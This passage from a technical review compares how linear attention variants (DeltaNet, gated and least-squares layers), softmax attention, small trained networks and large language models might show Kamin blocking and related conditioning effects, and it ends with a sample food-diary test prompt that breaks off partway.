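Key length also matters. In the calculations so far, a joint day has a longer key than a day with one food, but many DeltaNet layers rescale every key to length 1, which keeps the updates stable. The key for arvel and bonnick then becomes about (0.71, 0.71, 0). Even if the memory has learned arvel perfectly, it predicts only 71% of the reaction on the first joint day, and bonnick can gain from the rest. Qiao's formula for this case simplifies to the old index divided by √2, so 0.942 falls to 0.666, and no amount of training with arvel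 alone can raise the index above 0.71.

Similar cues reduce blocking further. Qiao varied the overlap between the keys for A and B from 0 to 0.6, where 1 means identical, and also varied how much the key for the pair contained something that neither cue had alone. The index fell steadily as both increased, to a low of 0.098. Soto explains the failures in rodents in a similar way. If the invented food names have similar keys, a weak effect in a prompt wouldn't rule out a delta rule.

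### One-step correction and exact least squares

DeltaNet corrects only its latest error. *MesaNet* (2025) introduced a layer that instead finds, at every token, the strengths that best fit all the lines so far, by minimizing the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty on large strengths. Both layers reduce squared error and show forward blocking, but they differ on backward blocking.

Suppose arvel and bonnick occur together on eight days and arvel then occurs alone on eight more, with a reaction every day. After the joint days, any two strengths that add up to 1 fit perfectly, and the penalty favors an even split of 0.5 each. Once the days with arvel alone are included, the best fit gives arvel a strength of 1 and bonnick a strength of 0. In Qiao's simulation with a very small penalty, the response to bonnick fell from 0.49997 to 0.00012. Under DeltaNet it stayed at 0.500, as the Rescorla-Wagner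 model predicts.

DeltaNet can even show the opposite of backward blocking when the keys for A and B overlap, because some of what the memory learns about A carries over to B. Later training with A raises the response to B from 0.5 to 0.641 if the overlap is 0.3, and to 0.783 if it is 0.6.

Least squares ignores the order of the lines, so it predicts equally strong forward and backward blocking. The size of the blocking depends on the penalty. With the diary's four days of each kind and a penalty of 1 instead of 0.001, bonnick ends at 4/29 = 0.14 in the blocking diary and 4/9 = 0.44 in the control, which gives an index of 0.69. A forward blocking result near 0.7 would therefore fit either exact least squares or a delta rule with suitable settings, and only a test with the order reversed would distinguish them.

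### One layer of softmax attention

Softmax attention compresses nothing, so it has no update rule to compare with a learning theory. The layer weights each stored value by how well its key matches the query, scales the weights to add up to 1, and returns the weighted average. As Wen, Shi and colleagues point out, this average mixes the original values and has no separate record of which part of a value was new. The joint days stay in the context in full, whatever came before them, so any competition has to arise at retrieval.

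If every line of the diary ended in a reaction, every average would be "reaction". The layer would output "reaction" for bonnick in both diaries, and even for a food that was in neither. The blocking index would be 0, but no other result would be possible. Qiao's overshadowing simulation has this problem for softmax attention, because it averages 12 identical outcomes and so must give a ratio of exactly 1.000.

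The dulmo days make the test more informative. Suppose a query for bonnick gives each line with bonnick ten times the weight of a line without it. In the blocking diary, the four joint days have a total weight of 40, the four arvel days a total of 4, and the four dulmo days a total of 4. Days with reactions account for 44 of the 48, so the response is 0.92. In the control diary, the cresp days replace the arvel days and have the same weight, so the response is again 0.92 and the index is still 0. Blocking would require arvel's lines to affect bonnick's answer differently from cresp's lines, and a single lookup by similarity cannot produce that difference.

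A small overshadowing effect is possible, for the same reason as in instance theories. If keys have length 1, the pair's key matches bonnick only 71% as well as bonnick's own key, and its weight falls from 10 to about 5. With equal numbers of dulmo lines, the response would be 0.84 after training with the pair and 0.91 with bonnick alone. The index is only 0.08, and it reflects the imperfect match rather than anything the layer had learned about arvel.

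Attention weights must add up to 1, so a line that gains weight takes it from the others, which people sometimes describe as tokens competing for attention. The shift in weight changes the answer only when the lines have different outcomes, which makes it conflict rather than cue competition.

### Latent inhibition and recency

Latent inhibition should not occur in any of the linear memories described so far, because early bonnick days without a reaction leave them unchanged. Softmax attention learns more slowly after such days, because their lines remain in the average. After ten of these lines and one reaction to bonnick, the response would be about 1/11 if all the lines match the query equally well, compared with nearly 1 if only the new line matches. Least squares gives nearly the same answer. The result resembles latent inhibition, but it comes from contradictory evidence rather than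 a loss of attention to the cue.

Qiao also built an experimental layer, PH-attention, whose learning rate depends on the cue's history, as Pearce and Hall proposed. It stores the size of recent errors for each feature of a key. In a simulation, it learned about a cue with changing outcomes 1.75 times as fast as about an equally familiar cue with a constant outcome. DeltaNet learned about both at the same rate.

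The rules differ even more on recency. In Qiao's simulations, after ten trials with the outcome and then ten without it, DeltaNet lost 97% of its response to A, softmax attention 50%, a Hebbian rule with slow forgetting 18%, and the plain Hebbian rule 0%. Softmax averaged equal numbers of both kinds of trial, so without information about position, their order would not have changed the result. When eight trials with a second outcome followed eight with the first, DeltaNet kept only 5.8% of the first association, while softmax kept 50% and the plain Hebbian rule kept all of it.

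The table lists the predictions for a single layer whose cues have distinct keys. The softmax row applies to contexts that include some lines with a different outcome, like those for dulmo.

| Layer | Blocking | Backward blocking | Overshadowing | Latent inhibition | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | No | No | No | No | No |
| Linear attention with forgetting | No | No | No | No | Yes |
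| DeltaNet | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes, but it fades | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exact least squares (MesaNet) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by averaging | No |
| Softmax attention | No | No | Slight | Yes, by averaging | Only with position information |

### What stacked layers could add

A second layer works on the output of the first, not on the original tokens, so the stored line for a joint day may already include information about arvel from earlier days. A stack of layers could therefore produce blocking even if no single layer could.

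Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, shows how this could work. It starts with a guess, measures the errors on all the examples and changes the guess a little to reduce them, then repeats. If every strength starts at zero, the first error on each line is the whole outcome, so the first step adds the outcome to every cue present. That is the Hebbian rule, and it produces no blocking. The second step uses what the first got wrong. For the food diary, with a step size of 0.1, the strengths of bonnick are:

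| Steps of gradient descent | Blocking diary | Control diary | Blocking index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

In principle, stacked attention layers can carry out such steps. The first layer calculates what the other lines predict for each day and subtracts it from that day's outcome, and the next layer combines the remainders. Qiao credits von Oswald et al. (2023) and Akyürek et al. (2023) with showing that transformers, the standard architecture for language models, can implement gradient descent in context. With enough steps, the strengths approach the least-squares solution, so a deep stack might show backward blocking too.

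The Bayesian account starts from the task a model performs rather than the steps it computes. A model that has learned to continue many kinds of text may behave as if it had prior beliefs about what could have produced the context and revised them with every line. If its prior beliefs about each cue's strength form a bell curve centered on zero, the average estimate after reading the diary is the least-squares solution with a penalty. If it instead assumes that each food either causes reactions or doesn't, the result is the causal inference described earlier, with an index of 0.49. Both versions predict that backward blocking is as strong as forward blocking, provided the foods' effects don't change over time.

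Causal masking in language models works against this symmetry. Each token can use only itself and earlier tokens, so nothing later in the prompt can revise the stored version of an earlier line. In the two-step example, the index without masking is 0.33 whichever phase comes first. With masking, each day uses only itself and earlier days. If the joint days come last, bonnick ends at 0.44 in the blocking diary and 0.60 in the control, for an index of 0.27. If the joint days come first, their stored versions can't change when arvel later appears alone, so bonnick ends at 0.60 in both conditions and backward blocking disappears.

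Masking doesn't rule out backward blocking in a deeper model. The test line comes last, so it can attend to the whole diary at every layer. A query for bonnick could first retrieve the joint days, pick up arvel from them, and in the next layer retrieve the days with arvel alone. This resembles Miller and Matzel's comparator hypothesis, in which competition arises only at the test.

There are good reasons to doubt that large models do any of this when they read a diary. A proof that a network can implement gradient descent shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training on ordinary text finds them. The model may instead use the examples to identify a task it already knows, as the experiments with random answers suggested. Full gradient descent and simple Bayesian inference also give the same result whatever the order of the examples, whereas Yang and colleagues found that language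 models favored earlier evidence. A Bayesian account can explain a preference for some positions by assuming different prior beliefs, but unless researchers specify those beliefs before the test, it is hard to say which result would count against the account.

### Delta-rule layers in current models

Several large models now combine delta-rule layers with softmax layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear were early examples, and their successors kept the design. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which extends Gated DeltaNet. Both have the same error term, but Kimi Delta Attention lets different parts of the memory fade at different rates (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). If all the rates are equal, it reduces to Gated DeltaNet.

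| Model | Delta-rule layers | Softmax layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48 (Gated DeltaNet) | 16 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Three in every four (Gated DeltaNet) | One in every four, sparse |
| Kimi K3 | 69 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 24 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 24, sparse |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 11, sparse |

The first row follows the layout on Qwen's model card. According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), Qwen versions 3.5 through 3.8 combine Gated DeltaNet with softmax attention, and Flash-Next is a preview of Qwen4. The Kimi figures come from Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, which dates the release of the K3.1 Pro weights to November 4, 2026. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes the last model.

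In each update, the layer described in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) shrinks its memory, computes the value the memory predicts for the current key, subtracts that prediction from the actual value and stores a share of the difference. This is the gated delta rule, for which Qiao derived fading blocking. Qwen's layers also rescale every key to length 1, so the 0.71 ceiling would apply if a pair's key were an equal mixture of two distinct keys.

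Hybrid models include softmax layers because a fixed-size memory can't reproduce every earlier token exactly. Even if a delta-rule layer has stored almost nothing about bonnick, a softmax layer can still find the lines from the joint days, where bonnick preceded a reaction. Training determines how much the final answer depends on each type of layer, so we can't tell from the layer counts whether a hybrid model will show blocking.

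Sparse attention reduces computation in the softmax layers by selecting only part of the context for each query, up to 2,048 token positions in K3.1 Pro. A line that the layer doesn't select can't contribute to that lookup, which might look like competition in a very long prompt. The whole food diary fits within the limit, so the restriction shouldn't affect a test of that size.

Not all linear attention layers use a delta rule. Qiao notes that MiniMax-01 combines softmax attention with a linear layer that has forgetting but no error term. Such a layer should produce no blocking by itself. Comparing MiniMax-01 with a Qwen model wouldn't isolate the effect of the delta rule, because the two also differ in size, training text and much else.

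The Qwen Team trained three models that are better suited to this purpose, each with 28 layers and 25 billion parameters and trained on 480 billion tokens. One used only full softmax attention. The other two replaced it in three of every four layers, one with Gated DeltaNet and the other with softmax attention restricted to the latest 128 tokens. The Gated DeltaNet model beat the full-attention model on eight of nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding, but none of these measured cue competition. Running the blocking and control diaries on these three models would show whether the delta rule's effect persists in a language model of that size.

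## Do small networks trained from scratch show blocking and overshadowing?

The predictions so far come from update rules with inputs chosen by hand. In a real network, training sets the keys, values and learning rates, and these may not produce blocking. Qiao therefore trained small networks from scratch and tested them on conditioning procedures that were not in their training. The DeltaNet networks showed blocking, though much less than the formula predicts, while the Hebbian and softmax networks showed almost none. The paper gives no figure for overshadowing in trained networks.

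### The networks and their training

The networks had one or two attention layers with a width of 128 and four heads. Each head is a copy of the attention mechanism with its own keys, values and queries. The networks had no multilayer perceptrons, which follow each attention layer in an ordinary language model and hold most of its weights.

Each token was a list of numbers containing both a cue and its outcome, so one token corresponded to a whole line in the food diary. In the main version, each cue had its own entries in the list, and a pair of cues was exactly the sum of its members. Other networks trained on dense cues, which had random numbers in every entry.

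Each training sequence contained 4 to 16 random cue-outcome pairs, and when a cue reappeared without its outcome, the network had to produce that outcome. With eight pairs, the one-layer DeltaNet networks reached an accuracy of 0.82 and the one-layer Hebbian networks reached 0.85, so a failure to learn the task can't explain why only one type showed blocking. Most results below are averages over three networks with different random starting weights.

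### Why the test needs a second outcome

The simplest score for an answer is its cosine with the correct outcome, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. On this measure, the blocking index was 0.084 for one-layer DeltaNet networks and 0.002 for Hebbian ones.

The cosine does not measure the size of a response, which is a serious drawback because blocking is a difference in size. If B retrieves half as much of outcome U after blocking training as in the control, but retrieves nothing else in either condition, the cosine is 1 in both, so it does not detect blocking.

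Qiao added a summation test to get around this. The network also learns to associate another cue, G, with a different outcome, W, and then receives B and G together. Adding W makes the direction of the output depend on how strongly B retrieves U. If G retrieves W and B retrieves U, both at full strength, the output is an equal mixture of the two outcomes, with a cosine of 0.71 to U. If B retrieves U at only half strength, the cosine falls to 0.45.

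The table shows the summation scores after four trials of A alone and four joint trials. A score of zero means the early A trials made no difference to the mixture.

| Networks | DeltaNet | Hebbian | Softmax | DeltaNet minus Hebbian (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, separate cues | 0.259 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.222 to 0.257 |
| Two layers, separate cues | 0.253 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.031 to 0.433 |
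| One layer, dense cues | 0.264 | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.227 to 0.251 |
| Two layers, dense cues | 0.228 | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.154 to 0.264 |

PH-attention, the experimental layer based on Pearce and Hall's theory, scored 0.278 in the first of these settings. The interval for two-layer networks with separate cues is wide because there were only three networks and their results differed greatly, but its lower end is still above zero.

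The softmax networks trained on simple pairs showed no blocking, but this doesn't establish whether a deeper network would show it after training on text. Two layers can carry out one lookup after another, and Qiao's two-layer softmax networks, with multilayer perceptrons added, perfectly solved a task that required this. The networks without blocking were trained on pairs simple enough that they didn't need to learn such a procedure.

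### More trials with A

A delta rule predicts more blocking after more trials with A, but extra trials also move the rest of the sequence to later positions. To control for position, Qiao put unrelated filler pairs at the start of the shorter sequences. In one-layer networks with separate cues, the gap between DeltaNet and Hebbian scores grew from 0.163 after one A trial to 0.220 after two and 0.240 after four.

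These gaps match the delta rule closely. The trained heads had an average learning rate of 0.678 on the A trials. At that rate, A should reach 69% of its four-trial strength after one trial and 91% after two. The measured gaps were 68% and 92% of the four-trial gap. If DeltaNet's advantage came from a difference between the architectures unrelated to the delta rule, it would probably not match these predictions so closely.

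But without the fillers, a single A trial produced a gap of 0.244, as large as the gap after four. With six and eight A trials, which moved the test later, the gap fell to 0.230 and 0.222. Position alone can therefore hide the effect of more training, even in a network this simple. A food diary that varies the number of arvel days would need fillers too.

### From 0.96 to 0.08

The original formula predicts a blocking index of 0.956 from the learning rates of the trained heads. Qiao measured 0.466 in what the heads retrieved and 0.083 in the cosine of the final output.

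The starting figure is itself an average over heads that learned at different rates. The three one-layer networks had 12 heads in total, and 11 learned fast enough for almost complete blocking after eight A trials. The remaining head was nearly inactive, with a rate of 0.076, and would reach an index of only 0.47.

The first loss comes from how the network represents pairs. The trained DeltaNet layers rescale every key to length 1, which by itself lowers the index to about 0.956/√2, or 0.68. The pair's key also pointed in a somewhat different direction from the sum of its members' keys, with an additivity score of 0.852.

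Overlapping keys account for more of the loss. The cues had no entries in common, but their keys had an average cosine of 0.219, partly because the layer makes every entry of a key positive before rescaling it. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) identifies key overlap as the only factor controlling interference between stored associations under either a Hebbian or a delta rule. Here, some of what the network learns about A carries over to B, as does some of what it learns about the irrelevant cue in the control. B therefore produces some response before it has been trained in both conditions, which brings their ratio closer to 1.

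A short calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that the keys for A, B and the control cue all have length 1 and the same overlap c with each other, that the pair's key is the rescaled sum, and that training continues until the errors disappear. The delta rule then gives:

blocking index = (1 − c)/√(2(1 + c))

With c at 0.219, B ends at 0.39 after blocking training and 0.78 in the control, which gives an index of 0.50. Qiao also tested cues that shared progressively more of their entries, so we can check the formula at other values.

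| Overlap between keys | Index from the formula | Measured at the heads | Cosine index at the output | Summation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.219 | 0.50 | 0.466 | 0.084 | 0.259 |
| 0.349 | 0.40 | 0.412 | 0.056 | 0.245 |
| 0.440 | 0.33 | 0.353 | 0.040 | 0.213 |
| 0.550 | 0.26 | 0.277 | 0.025 | 0.170 |

The formula fits better than it should, since it leaves out the inactive head and the imperfect additivity. If the additivity score is a cosine between the pair's key and the rescaled sum, including it would lower the first prediction to about 0.39. Still, length and overlap are enough to explain why the heads show roughly half the blocking the original formula predicts.

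The remaining drop, from 0.47 to 0.08, happens between the heads and the final output. Training rewarded the network only for the direction of its answer, so the later steps were not trained to preserve the answer's strength. Suppose the control response contains the outcome at strength 1 and unrelated material at strength 0.3, for a cosine of 0.96. If blocking cuts the outcome to 0.53 and leaves the unrelated material unchanged, the cosine falls only to 0.87, an index of 0.09.

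Results from 48 more networks with dense cues support this explanation. When the cues had only 32 entries, control cosines in the DeltaNet networks were between 0.96 and 0.99, and the cosine index was almost zero. The summation test still separated DeltaNet from the Hebbian rule by about 0.20 to 0.24.

The small figure at the output is therefore a poor measure of how much the network had learned about B. A blocked cue can produce a nearly normal answer when it appears alone and lose influence only when another cue predicts a different outcome. The food diary tests bonnick alone, so it could have the same problem with a language model if the probability of "reaction" is already close to 100% in the control.

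### Extinction and re-pairing

If a cue stops preceding its outcome, animals gradually stop responding to it, which psychologists call extinction. In re-pairing, the cue instead starts to precede a different outcome. A delta rule should weaken the old association in both cases, but the trained networks' results differed greatly between the two. The figures below are for one-layer networks, and the extinction tests used separate cues.

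| Network | Response lost in extinction | Share of the old association kept after re-pairing |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 3–33% | 0.065 |
| PH-attention | 8–18% | 0.356 |
| Softmax | 89–98% | 0.676 |
| Hebbian | 0.4% or less | 0.689 |

The re-pairing test used five trials with the old outcome and five with the new one. DeltaNet replaced nearly all of the old association, as expected from its update rule. Adding up to seven unrelated pairs between the re-pairing and the test did not change this result.

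The shares near 0.68 probably mean that the network mixed the two outcomes about equally, because an equal mixture has a cosine of 0.71 with each. But softmax attention can favor the latest pairing if the task requires it. When Qiao used a task in which every cue changed its outcome partway through and the network had to give the current one, softmax scored 1.000, DeltaNet 0.964 and the Hebbian rule 0.854.

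The extinction results fit the theory poorly. In the simulations, the delta rule lost more of its response than softmax attention did, but in the trained networks this order was reversed. An earlier version of the paper reported that trained DeltaNet networks lost 96% of their response. The current version reports a loss of 3–33% for tests at positions that had occurred in training.

This may be because every cue in training came with an outcome, so a cue followed by nothing was unfamiliar. The effect also depended heavily on the cues. In one-layer networks trained on dense cues, softmax lost only 3.1% of its response and DeltaNet 7.9%. These results don't support a general claim that either mechanism extinguishes better.

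### Does an extinguished response come back?

Animals often resume an extinguished response when they return to the place where they first learned it. This effect, called renewal, shows that extinction did not erase the original learning. Qiao paired a cue with an outcome in one context, extinguished the networks' response in a second, and then tested the cue in both. Qiao subtracted the response to a new cue in each context to remove any effect of the contexts themselves.

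In networks with separate cues, softmax attention showed renewal of 38.8% with one layer and 43.8% with two. Of the 21 networks with DeltaNet or PH-attention, 18 showed no renewal, but most of the DeltaNet networks had extinguished too little to have much to renew. The other three had all extinguished strongly and showed renewal of 15%, 62.4% and 85.8%. It is therefore unsettled whether delta-rule networks show renewal after real extinction, and so whether a delta rule erases what softmax attention only suppresses.

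Spontaneous recovery is the return of an extinguished response after a delay, without a change of context. Across 60 networks in 20 settings, the largest average rise was 0.29% of the original response. Two-layer DeltaNet networks at first seemed to recover by 8.11%, but the rise disappeared once Qiao compared the cue with one that had never appeared and tested only within the trained positions. The objection to the renewal result also applies here, since only six of the 21 settings in a later analysis had at least 10% extinction. Five of those six passed a test for recovery below 5%.

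### Attention to unreliable cues

Qiao also built a task where PH-attention's faster learning about cues with changing outcomes should help. Half the cues changed outcome every time they appeared, and the other half had a stable outcome obscured by noise. With high noise, PH-attention scored 0.7585 and DeltaNet 0.7602. A version with the ideal learning rate for each kind of cue scored 0.8321, so both had plenty of room to improve.

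Training had left the new mechanism almost inactive. PH-attention did beat DeltaNet by 0.0033, or 14% of the possible gain, when there was less noise and the record of past errors changed more slowly. An architecture that can reproduce an effect from animal learning may still not show it after training.

### Overshadowing remains untested

For overshadowing, Qiao reports only simulations with hand-chosen inputs, in which DeltaNet showed a strong effect and the Hebbian rule almost none. The difference could easily be smaller in trained networks, because the trained DeltaNet layers rescale the keys and the simulations did not.

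Suppose A is three times as strong as B and their keys don't overlap. When the pair's key is rescaled to length 1, B contributes only 0.32 to it, compared with 1 when B appears alone. With enough training under the delta rule, the response to B would then be 32% of the level it reaches when B is trained alone. A Hebbian rule with rescaled keys would give the same figure, because each joint trial would add 0.32 to the response to B instead of 1. Overshadowing in a trained DeltaNet network would therefore be weak evidence of error correction unless the Hebbian comparison also used keys of length 1.

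### How far the results carry over

The delta-rule layers in current language models resemble Qiao's networks in some important ways. *KDA+* (2026), a study of instability in these layers, also assumes keys of length 1. According to *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026), the strength of each update doesn't depend on how certain the stored association is. In Qiao's DeltaNet networks, the average learning rate fell from 0.678 on single cues to 0.502 on pairs. A large model could have quite different learning rates for food names, punctuation and the word "reaction".

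The trained DeltaNet networks had no forgetting gates, unlike Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. Nobody appears to have tested whether such gates make blocking fade in trained networks as they do in the simulations.

The inputs differ even more. Each synthetic token contained a complete cue-outcome pair, while a language model has to assemble that pair from several words before a layer can store it. A language model also has many more layers, including multilayer perceptrons, that could restore a weakened response or produce competition in another way. Its training text is full of redundant signals, unlike the random pairs these networks learned from.

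Training data can change how a network learns from its context even when the architecture stays the same. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) trained both transformers and 530 people on a rule-learning task. They varied how diverse and how repetitive the training examples were, then tested whether the learners applied the rule to new cases or recalled old ones. People and transformers responded to these changes in very similar ways. Softmax networks trained on sequences with redundant cues might therefore show blocking, even though Qiao's did not.

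No independent group appears to have replicated the blocking result as of early December 2026. The evidence that training preserves blocking in delta-rule networks comes from one researcher's experiments, mostly with three networks per condition. The results are unlikely to be due to chance, because they agree across four kinds of network and closely fit the number of A trials, but an error in code shared by all the experiments remains possible.

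## Do large pretrained language models show blocking?

Nobody appears to have tested this properly. Searches of arXiv and the web in early December 2026 found no study that gave a pretrained language model the blocking design together with its control. The search terms were "Kamin blocking", "backward blocking", "retrospective revaluation" (a general name for effects like backward blocking), "cue competition", "overshadowing" and "latent inhibition", plus the names of related tasks such as the food-allergy task. The searches did not cover PubMed or news sites, so they could have missed an experiment that appeared only in a psychology journal. Some results for "blocking" use the word to mean grouped practice, such as *Human Curriculum Effects Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (2024).

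When Qiao's paper appeared, nobody had tested its predictions on large hybrid models either. The closest evidence comes from experiments that each share part of the blocking design. Most used models that newer ones have since replaced.

### Explaining away

Suppose either a burglar or the wind can set off an alarm. If the alarm rings and you then learn that it is windy, a burglar seems less likely, because the wind already accounts for the noise. This inference is called explaining away, and it resembles the reasoning that can lead people to show blocking.

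In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave four models questions that 48 undergraduates had answered in an earlier study. One version stated that high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. It then described a society with high mobility and high urbanization and asked how likely low interest in religion was, from 0 to 100. When the first cause was present, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus lowered their ratings of the second more than the students did, an effect called explaining away. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro instead rated the second cause as more likely.

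Later work suggests that most models resemble the first pair. Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, measured explaining away as the drop in one cause's probability when the other cause turns out to be present rather than absent. The drop was 0.09 for the students. Of 30 models, 27 showed some drop, and 24 showed a larger drop than the students.

Dettki also fitted each model's answers with a small causal model, whose main settings are the strength of each cause and the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Models that explained away strongly had strengths of 0.75–0.99 and a background chance of at most 0.1. One known cause gives less reason to doubt another when something unmentioned may also have produced the effect. Suppose each cause is present half the time and the effect has occurred. With a strength of 0.9 and a background chance of 0.05, the probability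 of the first cause is 0.95 if the second is absent and 0.52 if it is present. With a strength of 0.5 and a background chance of 0.4, the probabilities are 0.64 and 0.55, which matches the students' drop of 0.09.

Explaining away also occurs without familiar content, at least in some models. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) replaced the variable names with random ten-character strings and, in some conditions, added irrelevant text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results barely changed across all eight combinations of content, distraction and prompting. The irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many other models, and asking them to reason step by step largely restored it. The researchers had no human data for the random names or the irrelevant text, so they could not compare the models' robustness with people's.

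These results show that many models can discount one cause when another is enough, but the prompts stated what the causes were. In a blocking test, the model has to learn which foods are harmful from a series of trials. The logic is similar, because "arvel is harmful" and "bonnick is harmful" are competing explanations of the reactions on days when both foods were eaten. Still, how strongly a model explains away does not establish whether it will show blocking. People explain away only weakly in these tasks but often show blocking in food-allergy tasks.

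### Learning about causes from trials

Two other lines of research do present evidence trial by trial. For *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, showing whether each patient had received a treatment and whether the patient had recovered. Recovery was equally common with and without the treatment, so the correct rating of the treatment's effectiveness was 0 out of 100.

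| Model | Mean rating | Share of ratings at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.74 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.54 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.07 | 20.5% |

Each list had only one candidate cause, so the experiment was not designed to test cue competition. It is indirectly related, though, because the Rescorla-Wagner model can treat the surroundings as a second cue that is present on every trial. If 40% of patients recover with or without the pill, the prediction errors average to zero only when the surroundings have a strength of 0.4 and the pill has none. On this account, people learn that the pill is useless because the surroundings outcompete it. A rule that only counted recoveries after taking the pill would attribute some effect to the pill, as the models did.

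However, the high ratings may have a simpler explanation. Carro and colleagues point out that models may avoid extreme numbers, which would raise the average when the correct answer is 0. Using invented names for diseases and treatments did not lower the ratings, which were slightly higher if anything. A blocking test therefore shouldn't rely on the model's rating of bonnick alone, even with invented foods.

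The other line of research uses the blicket detector, the machine from the experiments with children. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned it into a text game with four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. A model had up to 32 steps to place objects on the machine or remove them, and then had to identify the blickets. Depending on the rule, the machine turned on with either blicket or only with both.

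The models did worse with eight objects and when the machine needed both blickets. Poor exploration was partly responsible, since all of them improved when they received observations from a program that explored well. But even with these observations, GPT-4o did worse on the "both" rule than on the "either" rule. In a separate test with three objects, most models, like adults, favored the "either" rule even after seeing evidence for the "both" rule, whereas four-year-olds followed the evidence.

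The food diary follows an "either" rule, because arvel or cresp alone is enough to cause a reaction. The blicket results therefore suggest that models can make the kind of inference the diary requires. These results do not show blocking, because the experiment never changed one object's history while keeping the evidence about its partner the same. The game also has a correct answer for every object, whereas the diary does not determine bonnick's effect.

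Models may also already know tasks like this one. Dhole (2026) notes in *BabyReasoningBench* that most such developmental tasks are trivial for frontier models when written as text, and that books and websites discuss several of them at length. Dhole tested two very small models, which answered seven and eight of 11 blicket questions correctly. A large model would easily recognize a blocking test with blickets, which is one reason to prefer an unfamiliar cover story.

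### Associations without a second cue

In *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025) repeated a pair of tokens many times in the prompts of six open models and then gave the first token alone. All the models learned to supply the second, with peak accuracies of 90–100%. The researchers also compared the models' internal representations of the two tokens before and after learning. When the two representations were moderately similar at first, they became less similar, as some theories of human memory predict.

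This change was larger when the second token resembled many other tokens that might have followed the first. The competition Kolling and colleagues describe is among possible outcomes of one cue, and they never presented two cues together. In their study, Llama 2 7B became less accurate after about 40 repetitions, long before its context was full, so adding more arvel days to a blocking test will not necessarily strengthen learning about arvel.

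*ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 tasks labelled classical conditioning. Over four turns, each task paired a signal with a bad consequence, such as a type of file that made a tool fail. After two unrelated turns the signal returned, and the researchers checked whether the model's first action avoided the problem. The best of 17 models scored 65.3% on the whole benchmark, which also covers learned procedures and priming.

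These conditioning tasks are closer to Kamin's procedure than the causal questions are, but they lack his second phase, which would present a second warning sign together with the first. A blocking version could also be uninformative because the models scored only 17.6% on tasks that required inhibition, compared with 75.0% on those that required a preference. If a model rarely avoids the second sign even in the control condition, a reduction caused by blocking would be hard to detect.

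### Sensitivity to error is not enough

Researchers have also fitted the Rescorla-Wagner model directly to a language model's choices. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude 1.3, a model from 2023, choose between pairs of slot machines in four imaginary casinos. It made 96 choices in each of 50 runs, and every prompt listed the earlier results. The researchers fitted its choices with an equation in which V is the expected reward from one machine:

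change in V = learning rate × (reward − V)

The best fit had a learning rate of 0.87 when the reward was better than expected and 0.10 when it was worse. This may be evidence for a delta rule, and it suggests that good and bad surprises affected the choices differently. It doesn't test for cue competition, because the equation updates each machine using that machine's own error rather than the summed error that produces blocking. The two errors are identical when only one cue is present at a time.

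The summed-error and separate-error rules differ only when cues occur together, so data from single slot machines can't distinguish them. In the food diary, with a learning rate of 0.3, the summed error on the first joint day is 0.24 after four arvel days, so bonnick gains 0.07 and the blocking index is 0.76. If bonnick had its own error, that error would be 1, so bonnick would gain 0.30, as in the control, and the index would be 0.

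In another experiment, Schubert and colleagues also showed Claude what the machine it had not chosen would have paid. Each trial then showed two machines, but each had its own payout, so they weren't competing to predict a shared outcome. The difference in how Claude learned from good and bad surprises disappeared when the prompt described someone else making the choices, so the wording of a task can change what looks like a learning rule.

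Research on grammar has found a similar sign of error sensitivity. People are more likely to use a sentence structure they have just read, an effect linguists call structural priming. For example, reading "Anna gave a book to Ben" makes people more likely to say "Carl sent a letter to Dana" instead of "Carl sent Dana a letter". The effect is stronger when the first sentence uses a structure that is unusual for its verb. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) reports the same pattern in modern language models.

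*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains that this pattern follows from an error-driven update, because an unexpected structure produces a larger error. A theory in which recent structures simply remain active does not predict it. However, the error concerns how well one verb predicts a structure. To show competition, the experiment would need to include a second cue to the same structure and compare what the model learned about the verb with and without that cue.

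### A blocking test as a prompt

The food diary can be written out in full as follows.

```
This diary lists everything a patient ate each day and the result.
Day 1: arvel. Result: reaction
Day 2: dulmo. Result: none
Day 3: arvel. Result: reaction
Day 4: arvel. Result: reaction
Day 5: dulmo. Result: none
Day 6: arvel. Result: reaction
Day 7: arvel and bonnick. Result: reaction
Day 8: dulmo. Result: none
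Day 9: bonnick and arvel. Result: reaction
Day 10: arvel and bonnick. Result: reaction
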